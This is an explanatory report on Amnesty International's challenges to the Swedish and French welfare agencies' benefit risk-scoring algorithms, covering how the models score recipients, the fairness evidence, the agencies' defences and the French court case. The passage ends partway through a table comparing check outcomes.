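# Amnesty International's challenges to the Swedish and French welfare risk-scoring algorithms

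## How the two agencies score benefit recipients, and what Amnesty asks

In autumn 2024 Amnesty International called for two European welfare agencies to stop using algorithms that pick out benefit recipients for checks. On 15 October its French section and fourteen other organisations, led by the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to end scoring by the national family benefits fund (CNAF). The CNAF heads the network of local funds (CAF) that pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits. On 27 November Amnesty issued a press release calling on Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, to stop using its system. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the daily Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of that system the same day.

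Försäkringskassan stopped using its system in the summer of 2025, during an inquiry by Sweden's data protection authority (IMY). IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) then closed the case without ruling on whether the scoring had been lawful. The French case was still open in February 2026, when La Quadrature du Net responded to the CNAF in a brief, *Mémoire en observations* (2026). By then, the CNAF had replaced the algorithm with a new version.

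### From past checks to a risk score

A welfare agency pays benefits largely on the basis of what people declare about their income, work and household, and it has too few staff to verify everything. A risk score helps it choose which cases to check. The agency starts with files its staff have already checked, so it knows which ones contained a mistake. A statistical procedure compares the files with and without mistakes to calculate how strongly each recorded characteristic, such as receiving a certain benefit or having a grown-up child at home, is associated with mistakes. The agency uses the resulting formula to score its current recipients or claims, nearly all of them unchecked, and sends those with the highest scores to staff for investigation.

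A household's score is based on what turned out to be true of other households that looked similar on paper, and no one in this process observes a mistake in the household's own file.

The scores therefore depend on which past checks supply the examples. If the agency chose those files at random, the formula reflects how common mistakes are across all recipients. If staff chose files they already found suspicious, the formula will partly reproduce their suspicions, and groups they rarely checked will look safer than they are. The CNAF uses randomly chosen files. Försäkringskassan refused to tell the reporters whether it did the same.

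### Error, overpayment and fraud

An overpayment (in French, *indu*) is benefit money that the recipient was not entitled to, for whatever reason. A parent who forgets to report that a student daughter has started working may receive one. It is fraud only if the parent deliberately failed to report the change. Errors can also leave recipients underpaid. About a quarter of the money that CAF checks corrected in 2024 was owed to recipients.

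The French model predicts overpayments. The applicants themselves write in La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings*, the complaint of October 2024, that the purpose "is thus not to search for cases of fraud". The CNAF agrees. Its technical note on its newest model, Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), explains that all CAF checks look for mistakes in declarations, except those of a national unit for high-stakes fraud. In 2024, 7% of the checks that the model prompted ended in a finding of fraud, and these accounted for 26% of all the fraud the funds detected. The model is therefore of some use against fraud, even though nobody trained it to recognise intent.

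Amnesty International's *France*, the press release on the case, describes the algorithm as a way to identify people "potentially committing benefits fraud by receiving overpayments", which conflates fraud with overpayment. The complaint that Amnesty's French section signed correctly distinguishes the two.

In Sweden, the agency itself blurred the distinction between fraud and error. Försäkringskassan used its system to look for fraud, but Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the agency defined fraud in its estimates without testing whether mistakes were intentional.

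### The French model

The CAFs pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. About 32 million people live in those households, and the model draws on data about all of them. Every month the model scores each recipient's file between 0 and 1, and CAF inspectors receive a list of files ranked from highest score to lowest. In 2024 this led to 166,000 checks, a third of them on site and the rest based on documents.

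The CNAF builds the model by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here, the outcome is whether a file contains an overpayment of at least 600 euros in total, running over at least six months. To find out which files do, inspectors check several thousand randomly chosen files each year. For the 2026 model, the CNAF used 12,000 of these files, covering October 2021 to March 2023, and 18% of them had such an overpayment.

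The CNAF excludes underpayments from the target because, it says, most are corrected without an inspection. It estimates that 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. The six-month minimum is similarly meant to keep inspectors away from overpayments that would have been corrected anyway.

Logistic regression works with odds instead of percentages. A household with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. For each characteristic the model contains an odds ratio, the factor by which having that characteristic multiplies the odds when all else is equal. A factor above 1 raises the score and a factor below 1 lowers it. The calculation is

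odds = starting odds × first odds ratio × second odds ratio × …

score = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

and the second line keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The annex to Caf's note lists the odds ratios used in this example. The reference household receives less than 200 euros a month in benefits and no *prime d'activité*, a benefit that tops up low earnings. If its risk is 10% (a figure assumed for this example, not one from CNAF), its odds are 0.11. An otherwise identical household receives more than 250 euros a month in *prime d'activité* (odds ratio 2.7) and between 200 and 1,400 euros a month in total benefits (odds ratio 1.5). Together these differences multiply the odds by 4.05, to 0.45, which is a risk of about 31% (0.45 ÷ 1.45).

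So odds four times as high mean, in this case, a risk about three times as high. Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a multiple of the risk, and the higher the starting risk, the larger the error. Even at a risk of 31%, more than two out of three such households have, by the model's estimate, no overpayment of the kind it predicts. Factors can also lower the risk. If a professional guardian manages the second household's file, an odds ratio of 0.3 brings its risk down to about 12%.

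The CNAF gives a reason for each factor. Recipients of the *prime d'activité* have to declare many kinds of income every quarter, so mistakes are easy to make. Total benefits are a factor partly because of arithmetic. A household receiving 50 euros a month would reach the 600-euro threshold only if every payment for a full year were wholly undue, while one receiving 1,000 euros a month can reach it quickly.

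The 2026 model also accounts for a reform of income declarations. Since March 2025 (October 2024 in five pilot funds), the CAFs have pre-filled much of the income declaration for two benefits, the *prime d'activité* and the minimum income (RSA), with data from employers and social security bodies. This should remove many errors. But a check can reach back two years, so the CNAF built one set of odds ratios for the months before the reform and another for the months after, and weights the two results by the number of months. The figures above come from the first set. In the second, the same two characteristics have odds ratios of 2.6 and 1.8, which would raise the assumed 10% to about 34%. For a score at the start of January 2026, with fourteen months before the reform and ten after it, the weighted average is roughly 32%. The first set drops out in March 2027.

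This is the fourth model since 2010. The models are named below by the year the CNAF built or deployed them. The 2026 model also appears in official and court documents as the "2025" model, after the year it was built.

| Model | In use | Variables in the model | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2010 to 2014 | | CNAF released part of it in March 2023 |
| 2014 | 2014 to 2019–20 | | CNAF released part of it in March 2023, holding back variables that might still be in use |
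| 2018 | 2019–20 to the end of 2025 | 41, out of 4,360 examined | Still undisclosed in February 2026 |
| 2026 | Since January 2026 | 17 for months before the income reform, 11 for months after | CNAF published it on 15 January 2026 |

When the fifteen organisations went to court, they had not seen the code of the 2018 model, which was then in use, so they argued from its predecessors and the CNAF's own descriptions. La Quadrature du Net had asked for the code in 2022. The CNAF refused, and it handed over the two oldest versions only after France's commission on access to administrative documents found that they could be released. La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 code again in January 2026 and had received no answer when it filed its February brief.

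### The Swedish system

The same calculation isn't possible for Sweden, because Försäkringskassan has released nothing comparable. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) dates the machine-learning system to 2013 at the latest. Lighthouse Reports describes several algorithms that score hundreds of thousands of people, but its data and IMY's later inquiry concern only the temporary parental benefit (VAB), which compensates parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The data cover more than 6,000 people whom the algorithm flagged in 2017.

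According to Amnesty International, Försäkringskassan has two kinds of investigation for people who are flagged. Ordinary caseworkers run one, and they allow for the possibility that the person made a mistake. A control department runs the other when the agency suspects a crime. The people with the highest scores went automatically to the control department, whose investigators can go through a person's social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours. Some parents waited for their money during investigations, and Lighthouse Reports describes families who could not pay for essentials.

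In France, a high score puts a file on a list for inspectors whose stated task is to find mistakes. In Sweden, the score also determined which kind of investigation a person faced, and so whether the agency began by suspecting a crime.

The reporters first asked for information in October 2021. Over the next three years they sent dozens of freedom-of-information requests and went to court twice, but the agency turned down nearly everything. It would not disclose how many people its algorithms had flagged or how it arrived at its fraud estimates. It even declared confidential some information it had already printed in its annual reports. It said disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. The reporters instead got their data from the Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF), which reviews the agency and had obtained the same dataset for a critical report in 2018.

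### What each side wants

Amnesty wants both systems stopped and did not offer to accept a corrected version of either. In both countries it relies on the rights to equality and non-discrimination and to privacy, and for Sweden it adds the right to social security. In France the demand is also part of a legal case. The applicants wrote to the CNAF's director in July 2024 asking for an end to the scoring. The director did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal, and the applicants want the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal. Amnesty also asked the European Commission, which was then preparing guidance on the EU's AI Act, to define "social scoring", which the act bans, clearly enough for the ban to apply to discriminatory fraud-detection and risk-scoring systems. It conceded that it could not tell whether the CNAF's system fell under the ban.

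The CNAF wants to keep scoring recipients. It has about 700 sworn inspectors for on-site checks and argues that, with so few, it must send them where a large overpayment is most likely. It expects to do more data-mining checks, since the income reform makes many other checks unnecessary and frees staff for this work and for serious fraud. Försäkringskassan defended its system in 2024, but after the suspension a spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that the agency had no plans to bring it back, because absence data from employers should now give fairly accurate results. The agency still uses data to direct its checks. Its 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, lists "various types of checks" among the uses of its data-driven methods.

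Amnesty uncovered neither system itself. Before both cases, it had reported on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (2021) and challenged Serbia's semi-automated welfare registry before that country's constitutional court. Its report on Denmark's welfare agency came out on 13 November 2024, after the French complaint and two weeks before the Swedish demand. In France it is one of the fifteen original applicants, in a coalition that had grown to 25 organisations by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The complaint draws on code that La Quadrature du Net obtained, and Amnesty states that it did not investigate the cases of anyone the CNAF's model had flagged. Amnesty had a smaller role in Sweden, where it reviewed the reporters' method and analysis, made suggestions and discussed the findings with them in terms of human rights.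 Its charge of discrimination there therefore depends on their analysis of the 2017 data.

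## Sweden: the evidence of bias, the agency's defence and the suspension

The case against the Swedish system began in 2018, when the ISF, a state inspectorate, examined the algorithm for temporary parental benefit and concluded that it "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The inspectors compared the errors staff found in randomly selected claims with those they found in claims the algorithm had selected. If a group accounted for a much larger share of the second set of errors than of the first, the algorithm was selecting that group more often than its errors justified. Försäkringskassan rejected the conclusion, saying it was unclear whether such comparisons were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment".

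The ISF's dataset, which Lighthouse Reports later obtained, covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and shows whether investigators found a mistake in each person's application. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the algorithm chose 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random control sample. In its summary, Lighthouse less precisely describes all 6,129 as flagged by the algorithm.

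The data came in five versions, each broken down by one characteristic: sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income or education. In Swedish official statistics, a person has a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad.

### What the reporters measured

Statisticians have proposed dozens of definitions of a fair algorithm, and the reporters tested six. Three matter most here:

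- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the algorithm picks. Equal selection rates ("demographic parity") take no account of who made mistakes.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people picked among those in a group who made no mistake.
- Precision is the share of people with a mistake among those whom the algorithm picked. Equal precision goes by the name "predictive parity".

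The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the rate for the opposite group.

| Group | Selection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (against men) | more than 1.5 | more than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background (against Swedish background) | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree (against a degree) | more than 3.3 | more than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median (against above) | nearly 3 | more than 3 | 1.09 |

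The fourth test measured false negatives, people with mistakes whom the algorithm did not flag. These were more common among men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners. The fifth, "equal burden", compares a group's share of the people flagged with its share of the people who had mistakes in the random sample. The sixth was the ISF's own comparison. In both the fifth and sixth tests, all four groups in the table carried more than their share of the burden.

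These are relative figures. About 978,000 people applied for the benefit in 2017, and the algorithm selected roughly one in 190 for checks. Even in the groups it selected at higher rates, most people were not investigated.

### Why the measures disagree

The precision column doesn't match the rest of the table. The algorithm's flags were correct more often for people with foreign backgrounds, people without degrees and people on low incomes than for people with Swedish backgrounds, graduates and higher earners respectively. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that, by this measure, the latter three groups are the disadvantaged ones.

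Conflicts like this are hard to avoid when mistakes are more common in one group than in another. Take an invented example with two groups of 1,000 claimants. In group A 200 people made a mistake, and in group B 100 did. An algorithm finds half of the mistakes in each group, and half of its flags are right in each group:

- In A it flags 200 people, 100 of them wrongly. That is 12.5% of the 800 who made no mistake.
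- In B it flags 100 people, 50 of them wrongly. That is 5.6% of the 900 who made no mistake.

Precision is equal, but a blameless person in A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. Suppose the agency adjusts the algorithm to flag 10% of blameless people in both groups, while still finding half the mistakes. It then flags 180 people in A, of whom 100 (56%) had made mistakes, and 140 in B, of whom 50 (36%) had. The false-positive rates are now equal, but precision differs. The algorithm could have equalised both measures if the two groups had made mistakes equally often.

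Which measure should be used depends partly on whose interests count. Lighthouse Reports observes that governments tend to prefer precision, which measures how often checks are worth making, while civil rights groups look at who gets investigated.

This dispute hardly arises for women. The mistakes recorded among people the algorithm selected depend on whom it selected, so only a random sample can show how often each sex makes mistakes in general. In the random control sample, women made mistakes no more often than men, so a difference in underlying mistake rates can't justify the difference in selection. Women are also the only one of the four groups to fare worse on every measure.

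If women and men make mistakes equally often, and flags on women were right almost as often as flags on men, then a woman with a mistake was about 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as a man with one (1.5 ÷ 1.08). The algorithm therefore seems to have been better at detecting the kind of mistakes women make, or the circumstances in which they make them. Nobody outside the agency can say why, because it has disclosed neither the code nor the variables.

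The sample includes only about 460 men, so it could miss a difference of a few percentage points between the sexes, though that would be small beside the gap in selection. The data cover one benefit in one year, and the agency refused to provide newer figures, so the pattern may have changed before the model went out of use. Because each version of the data shows only one characteristic, the reporters couldn't test whether women with a foreign background fared worse than either group as a whole.

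### The agency's own test of equal treatment

After the ISF's criticism, Försäkringskassan designed its own fairness procedure, which the reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The agency first compares a group's share of the people flagged with its share of the random sample. The model fails for that group if the share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. The agency takes the second step only if the model fails the first. This step compares the group's share of everyone flagged with its share of the correct flags, and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If the model fails that too, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

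The reporters ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second, so the agency could have used the model unchanged.

This reflects the thresholds more than the model. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the people flagged could fall almost to 22% before the procedure registered a disparity. At that point the algorithm would be picking about three and a half women for every man. A group that passes the first step never reaches the second, so the agency does not have to consider whether its overrepresentation is justified. The agency confirmed in an interview that it uses the procedure but would not release any results.

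### Försäkringskassan's defence

When the reporters presented their analysis, the agency disputed that the figures showed a disadvantage. It did not dispute the figures themselves or the method, according to Lighthouse Reports.

At its strongest, the agency's defence is that it has a duty to stop incorrect payments and cannot check every claim. On this argument, its models find mistakes more accurately than random selection, so fewer blameless people are checked for the same number of mistakes found. The defence also holds that banks and insurers work in the same way, and that a human investigator always makes the final decision on a flagged claim. In a statement to Computer Weekly in November 2024, the agency added that people entitled to benefits "will receive them regardless of whether their application was flagged", and that the system complied fully with Swedish law.

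The point about accuracy is serious, and the 2017 data do not contradict it. The point about human decisions is weaker, since it applies only to the outcome of an investigation, and the investigation itself burdens the people investigated. In a report to the government that May on its work with AI, Försäkringskassan (2025) explained that most of its risk profiles (its term for the models and criteria that select cases) trigger checks after payment, but that for temporary parental benefit it also checks applications before paying. A parent with a valid claim who is flagged at that stage can therefore have to wait for the money.

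The ISF has also criticised how the agency investigates suspected benefit crime. According to a separate reply from Försäkringskassan (2025), the ISF found that the agency had taken too little account of people's privacy, for instance during unannounced home visits. The ISF also questioned whether some measures had a legal basis. The agency answered that it was training staff and reviewing the quality of its investigations every year. The criticism concerns fraud investigations in general, but people with the highest risk scores went straight into them.

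The human investigator is not a complete safeguard either. In its May 2025 report, the agency warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to follow a system's output uncritically, and added that the risk grows as the system becomes less transparent. It is also hard to see what the agency's fairness procedure is for if being investigated is no disadvantage. When asked about this, the agency replied only that it had found it "appropriate" to create one.

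The agency's case for secrecy has some force for the variables and thresholds, since a person planning to cheat could shape a claim around them. It is much weaker for results by group, because parents who learn that the algorithm over-selects people born abroad cannot change where they were born. The ISF had already published aggregate results of this kind, and the agency declined to explain how disclosing them would help anyone evade a check. The CNAF has since published the full source code of its current model. Lighthouse Reports quotes Anders Viseth, who oversees the Swedish algorithm, as replying "I don't think we need to be" when asked whether the agency ought to be more open.

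### How much fraud there is

The case for both the scoring and the secrecy depends on the claim that parents defraud this benefit on a large scale. Försäkringskassan (2023) estimated that it wrongly paid out 1,394 million kronor in temporary parental benefit in 2021, or 13.8% of spending on it. Almost all of this came from claimants' errors, and the agency classed the errors behind 57% of that money, nearly 800 million kronor, as intentional.

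The first figure is well supported by random samples. In the sample that the reporters examined, caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. The second figure depends on how the agency defined fraud. It had not checked intent, and counted an application as fraud if it contained two or more incorrect days. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. The reporters calculated that a four-day rule would cut the share to just over 6%. The agency would not say why it had chosen two days, again arguing that the answer would help fraudsters.

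The number from investigations is much smaller. In 2022 the agency's investigators looked into 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 (about 30%) to the police. The next year prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, fewer than one in four of which ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83).

These numbers do not support the 800 million figure, but they do not show that fraud is rare either. The cases in the two years are not necessarily the same ones, criminal courts require a high standard of proof, and most applications are never investigated. The agency has established only that mistakes are common and expensive, which is a good reason to check claims but a poor reason to start by suspecting a crime.

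### Amnesty's demand and the AI Act

Amnesty International based its statement of 27 November 2024 on the reporters' findings. On equality, it accused the agency of discriminating by sex, foreign background, income and education. On social security, it described people who had faced delays and legal hurdles in getting benefits after being wrongly flagged. On privacy, it pointed to the fraud investigators' powers and called the system "akin to a witch hunt". It also cited a 2020 warning from the agency's then data protection officer, who thought the agency had no legal basis for profiling people. Finally, it raised the prospect of a scandal like the Dutch one, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud.

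The statement goes further than the data in two places. It says that the six tests "confirmed" the targeting of marginalised groups, but omits that precision gives the opposite result for three of the four. "Based on" also suggests that the model used these characteristics as inputs, and nobody outside the agency knows whether it did. The unequal results are enough to demand a justification, but a model can produce them without any variable for sex or origin. Swedish law also treats the four groups differently. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) lists the grounds in the Discrimination Act, which include sex and ethnicity but not income or education. Amnesty based its argument on human rights, which are broader than that act.

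Amnesty was more careful about the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The act bans social scoring and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including those that authorities use to determine access to essential benefits. An authority must assess the risks to human rights before using such a system. Amnesty said the agency's secrecy and the vague wording of the ban made it difficult to tell whether the Swedish system was banned or high-risk.

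The ban has applied since February 2025, but the timetable for the high-risk requirements is less settled. In a parliamentary answer that month, the Swedish government said the regulation would apply from August 2026 (Regeringen, 2025). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for this category of system to December 2027 at the latest. In December 2026, a benefits agency is therefore bound by the ban, but whether it must also meet the high-risk requirements depends on whether the postponement was adopted.

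Försäkringskassan has since partly answered Amnesty's question. In its May 2025 report, the agency classed AI for preventing benefit crime as high risk. In March 2026 it told the government that the ban on social scoring limits how it may use data to build risk profiles. It did not say whether the old model had breached that ban.

In the government's brief response in February 2025, the minister noted that discrimination in social insurance is illegal and that anyone affected can complain to the Equality Ombudsman, and assumed that the agency applied the law correctly. But people can complain only if they know there is something to complain about, and David Nolan of Amnesty had told the reporters that most people had no idea an algorithm had flagged them. Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, later found the same weakness more widely when it reviewed seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan.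 It found that they do too little to map the risk of ethnic discrimination in their decisions, and that no complaint to the ombudsman about such discrimination had led to consequences for any of them. It did not investigate whether the agencies actually discriminate. The government agreed that these gaps could leave discrimination undetected, and instructed the ombudsman to help agencies look for it.

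### The inquiry and the end of the model

IMY opened its inquiry on 19 June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons and attached a copy. IMY asked how the agency selected parents for checks, whether it used AI, whose data it processed (including people who had not applied for anything) and for how long. It also requested the agency's data protection impact assessment, if there was one. IMY planned to ask later whether all this was lawful.

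The case never reached that stage. In an answer that arrived on 5 September, the agency said it had stopped using the machine-learning model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. It could have issued a reprimand, an order or a fine. It made no ruling, so the data protection officer's doubt about the legal basis remains unresolved.

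The agency told Computer Weekly that it stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the AI Act. It also mentioned employer data, which explains why it sees no need to bring the model back, but not why it withdrew the model that summer. The timing suggests that the inquiry played a part. As late as 26 May the agency was calling risk profiles "an effective tool" against benefit crime, yet it withdrew the model about six weeks after IMY's letter. Neither authority has said that the inquiry led to the withdrawal. The link between the journalism and the inquiry is documented, but Amnesty's part is harder to trace because IMY mentions Amnesty in neither the letter nor the decision.

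Amnesty had asked the agency to stop using its AI systems, but the agency stopped using only one model for one benefit. It has said only that it has no current plans to use that profile for that benefit again. Its March 2026 report describes a profile in use for sickness benefit, which compares payments with employers' monthly declarations to find people who received wages and benefit for the same period. This comparison can reveal a contradiction in a person's own records, so it has a firmer basis than a score learned from other people's cases.

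A pilot project that combines risk-based selection with network analysis looks more like a successor. The agency started it after an internal assessment attributed 80% of deliberate wrong payments to a small group, which it put at 8%. The agency reports that the pilot has produced larger repayment claims and more police reports than its ordinary leads. It says it assesses AI systems for discrimination before use wherever discrimination is a risk, but it has not published an assessment for the pilot.

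An official inquiry has proposed giving Försäkringskassan broader powers to process personal data, and the agency supports much of the proposal. In its response, *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro (SOU 2025:108)*, Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) welcomed better data handling but warned of opacity and discriminatory outcomes.

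Sweden has also set up a separate Payments Agency (Utbetalningsmyndigheten) to prevent and detect incorrect payments across the whole welfare system. Blom Lussi (*Automated welfare surveillance in the datafied welfare state*, 2026) studies the policy documents behind the agency and treats it as a form of automated surveillance. Its remit is "system-wide data analysis", which could include risk scores for individual people, but the phrase alone does not show that the agency produces them.

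## France: does the score decide who is checked, and is it necessary?

The question of whether the Swedish model was lawful lapsed when the agency withdrew it. The CNAF is still scoring households in France, and the applicants have challenged the lawfulness of this before the Conseil d'État (case no. 498440). The Conseil d'État hears challenges to the CNAF's regulations as first and last instance, so no French court could overturn its ruling on appeal.

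### The course of the case

The dispute began over source code. In December 2022, France's commission on access to administrative documents said the public was entitled to see the models the CNAF had retired, but the CNAF could withhold the one in use because it might reveal fraud. When the CNAF released the retired models, it blacked out 6 of the 37 variables in the 2010 model and 3 of the 35 in the 2014 model.

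The director did not reply to the applicants' letter of July 2024. This silence became an implied refusal on 16 September, and the applicants went to court a month later. In briefs of February and March 2025, the CNAF and the ministry responsible for it asked the court to reject the application. Ten more organisations, including the trade union confederation CGT and the digital rights network EDRi, intervened in support of the applicants on 20 November 2025. La Quadrature du Net announced the interventions the following January.

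The applicants still had not seen the 2018 model. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, their reply of 10 December 2025, they asked the court to order the CNAF to produce the model's code and odds ratios. By their account, the CNAF was arguing that it had lawfully refused to release the code and that they therefore could not prove what the model did. They answered that this argument would make any secret algorithm impossible to challenge. They added that if the CNAF ignored an order, the court should treat their allegations as established, as it has done since 1954 when an administration does not respond.

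On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published its new model, including its coefficients. Five days later it filed another brief in which, according to La Quadrature du Net, it still defended the secrecy of the current code and did not mention the publication. The CNAF may have meant the 2018 model, which the case had been about until then. But that model has now been retired too, and the commission's 2022 reasoning seems to support releasing it.

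In a press release of 20 January, posted by the trade union federation Solidaires, the coalition said that written exchanges would end that month and that a hearing was likely in the spring. The last confirmed step is the applicants' brief of 30 January 2026. No report of a hearing, a judgment or a referral to the CJEU had surfaced by early December, though any of these may have gone unreported.

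The applicants want a referral if the Conseil d'État has any doubt about EU law. Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer at La Quadrature du Net, argued in the press release that a CJEU ruling would apply across Europe. They have drafted questions on four points:

- whether a benefits agency's scoring falls under Article 22 of the GDPR when a threshold puts people on a list for checks;
- whether scoring that draws on the data of nearly half the French population violates the essence of the rights to privacy and data protection, or is at least disproportionate;
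- whether such scoring is indirect discrimination if it greatly increases checks on groups such as single parents and people with low incomes;
- whether associations that represent no identified victim can rely on the rule that shifts the burden of proof to the defendant in discrimination cases.

### A new model in the middle of the case

The French applicants are challenging the CNAF's refusal to stop scoring, and the scoring continues. Replacing the 2018 model therefore does not end their case in the way that the withdrawal ended the Swedish inquiry.

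The applicants' January brief also makes a fallback argument, based on a 2021 ruling in which the Conseil d'État set out what a court may do with a regulation that was lawful at first but has since become unlawful. The court first considers whether to annul the regulation. If it declines, it can repeal the regulation for the future, based on the circumstances on the day it rules. The applicants ask for repeal from 1 January 2026, arguing that the new model is itself discriminatory.

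The court can read every variable and coefficient in the 2026 model, which helps with the discrimination claims. But every figure the parties have exchanged about how inspectors use the list, and about what their checks find, comes from the previous model, which is no longer in use. The court may therefore have to judge the current model on that older evidence in the two disputes that follow.

### Does the score make the decision?

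Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions. The CJEU reads it as having three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The CNAF's system may fall under Article 22 even though an inspector opens every model-led check. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a German company that calculates, for lenders, how likely people are to repay their debts. As La Quadrature du Net quotes the judgment, calculating such a probability is already an automated decision if it "decisively" guides what the lender does next. Having a person act on the score is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22 if that person merely follows it.

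The applicants argue that calculating the score is itself the decision, and that no human takes part in it. They say the score then guides the checks, because files that score above a certain level go onto a "data-mining list". Inspectors have to work through this list, with targets for how many of its files they check in a given period.

The CNAF replies that the only decision is whether to open a check, and that an inspector makes it. Inspectors do not see the scores, can use other information and may depart from the ranking. As evidence, the CNAF produced a table of what happened to files in the twelve months after the 2018 model scored them. It shows that 37% of the files that scored 0.9 or more had not been checked.

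The applicants draw the opposite conclusion from the same table. Inspectors checked 28% of files with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 54%, 60% and 63% of files in the next three bands. The applicants add that hiding the scores makes little difference when the files are listed in order of score.

I'd be easy to read too much into this table.

A file may go unchecked because an inspector looked at it and saw no reason to go further, which would be real human judgement. It may also go unchecked because the local fund ran out of staff time or because inspectors had checked the household recently, and in those two cases nobody has overruled the ranking. Under the 2018 model, the CNAF required at least 12 or 18 months between checks, and it planned to require 24 from March 2026.

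The table also does not show which kinds of check it counts. The CAFs carried out about four million on-site and documentary checks in 2021, for 13.66 million households, so a household with an unremarkable score also had a fair chance of being checked. If the table includes all these checks, some of the 63% had nothing to do with the score. The applicants object that mixing the types understates the score's influence, but mixing them could also overstate it.

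The CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics committee working group on the new model, warns of a "real risk" that the scoring will count as automated decision-making under SCHUFA even with a person involved. The group took the 37% as a sign that checks are not automatic, but the minutes also record that inspectors check the top 1% of scores almost exhaustively. Both can be true if considerably more than 1% of files score 0.9 or above, or if the two figures count different kinds of check. Either way, the score comes close to deciding whether households at the very top of the list are checked.

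A log of what inspectors do with the list would do much to settle this dispute. It would need to record how many files they set aside after reading them and why, how often they pick a file from far down the list, and what their targets require. If they seldom set aside a highly ranked file on its merits, the score is decisive in the SCHUFA sense, whatever share of files goes unchecked. The working group recommended repeating the twelve-month count for the new model, but a count without reasons would leave the same gap.

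The remaining condition is a significant effect. The CNAF's argument that a check "simply" requires a recipient to answer an inspector's requests is the weakest part of its reply. An inspector on site can enter the home, read documents and question neighbours, and the applicants cite an account of one who counted the toothbrushes in the bathroom. They also cite a study the CNAF commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois, who found that inspectors tend to treat selection by the model as a presumption of fraud and to steer their inquiries accordingly. A request for a few documents is milder, though, and two thirds of model-led checks in 2024 were of that kind. SCHUFA concerned people applying for loans, and the CJEU could usefully clarify whether selection for a check is comparable.

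The applicants also argue that the CNAF faces a dilemma. If the score has no significant effect on who gets checked, they say, it cannot be necessary for targeting checks, and the GDPR forbids processing personal data without need. But a score could improve the choice of files without dictating it, and the CNAF has to show that its system does this.

If Article 22 applies, the CNAF needs one of its exceptions. Recipients have neither consented nor signed a contract, which leaves authorisation by national law. The French Data Protection Act allows fully automated "individual administrative decisions", provided they use no sensitive data. The applicants reply that a score is not such a decision, because nobody signs it or notifies the recipient, and in French law it only prepares the later decision to check. They therefore need the score to be a decision in EU law but not in French law. That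 is possible, since the CJEU defines the EU term independently, but the result would be odd, because an agency could use an algorithm to grant or refuse a benefit without human involvement but not to suggest a file to an inspector.

They also object that the models use sensitive data, because receipt of the disability allowance AAH reveals something about a person's health. That was true of the 2014 model, but the variables they list as raising the score in the 2026 model do not include the allowance.

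### Does the model find more than other methods?

Under the GDPR an agency may process only the data it needs for its purpose. The CJEU has held that processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. So the dispute depends first on what inspectors would find if they chose files in some other way.

The CNAF had told the access commission that model-led checks were 6% of all on-site and documentary checks but accounted for almost a quarter of the overpayments found. The applicants rightly object to this comparison, because on-site checks are more thorough and find more money, and a much larger share of model-led checks takes place on site. Using the CNAF's figures, the applicants separate the two types of check. In 2021 the model triggered 69% of on-site checks, and these accounted for 49% of the money that on-site checks found. In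 2019 the model's on-site checks found an overpayment in 60.2% of cases, against an average of 55%. Its documentary checks found one in 26% of cases, against 47% for checks on the consistency of declared income.

The applicants conclude that better methods exist. Their own tables give a more mixed picture once the totals are divided by the number of checks:

| Type of check | Share finding an overpayment, 2019 | Average found per check, 2021 |
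|---|---|---|
| On site, model-led | 60.2% | about €1,630 |
| On site, all others | about 43% (estimate) | about €3,680 |
| Documentary, model-led | 26% | about €460 |
| Documentary, income consistency | 47% | |
| Documentary, all except model-led | | about €100 |

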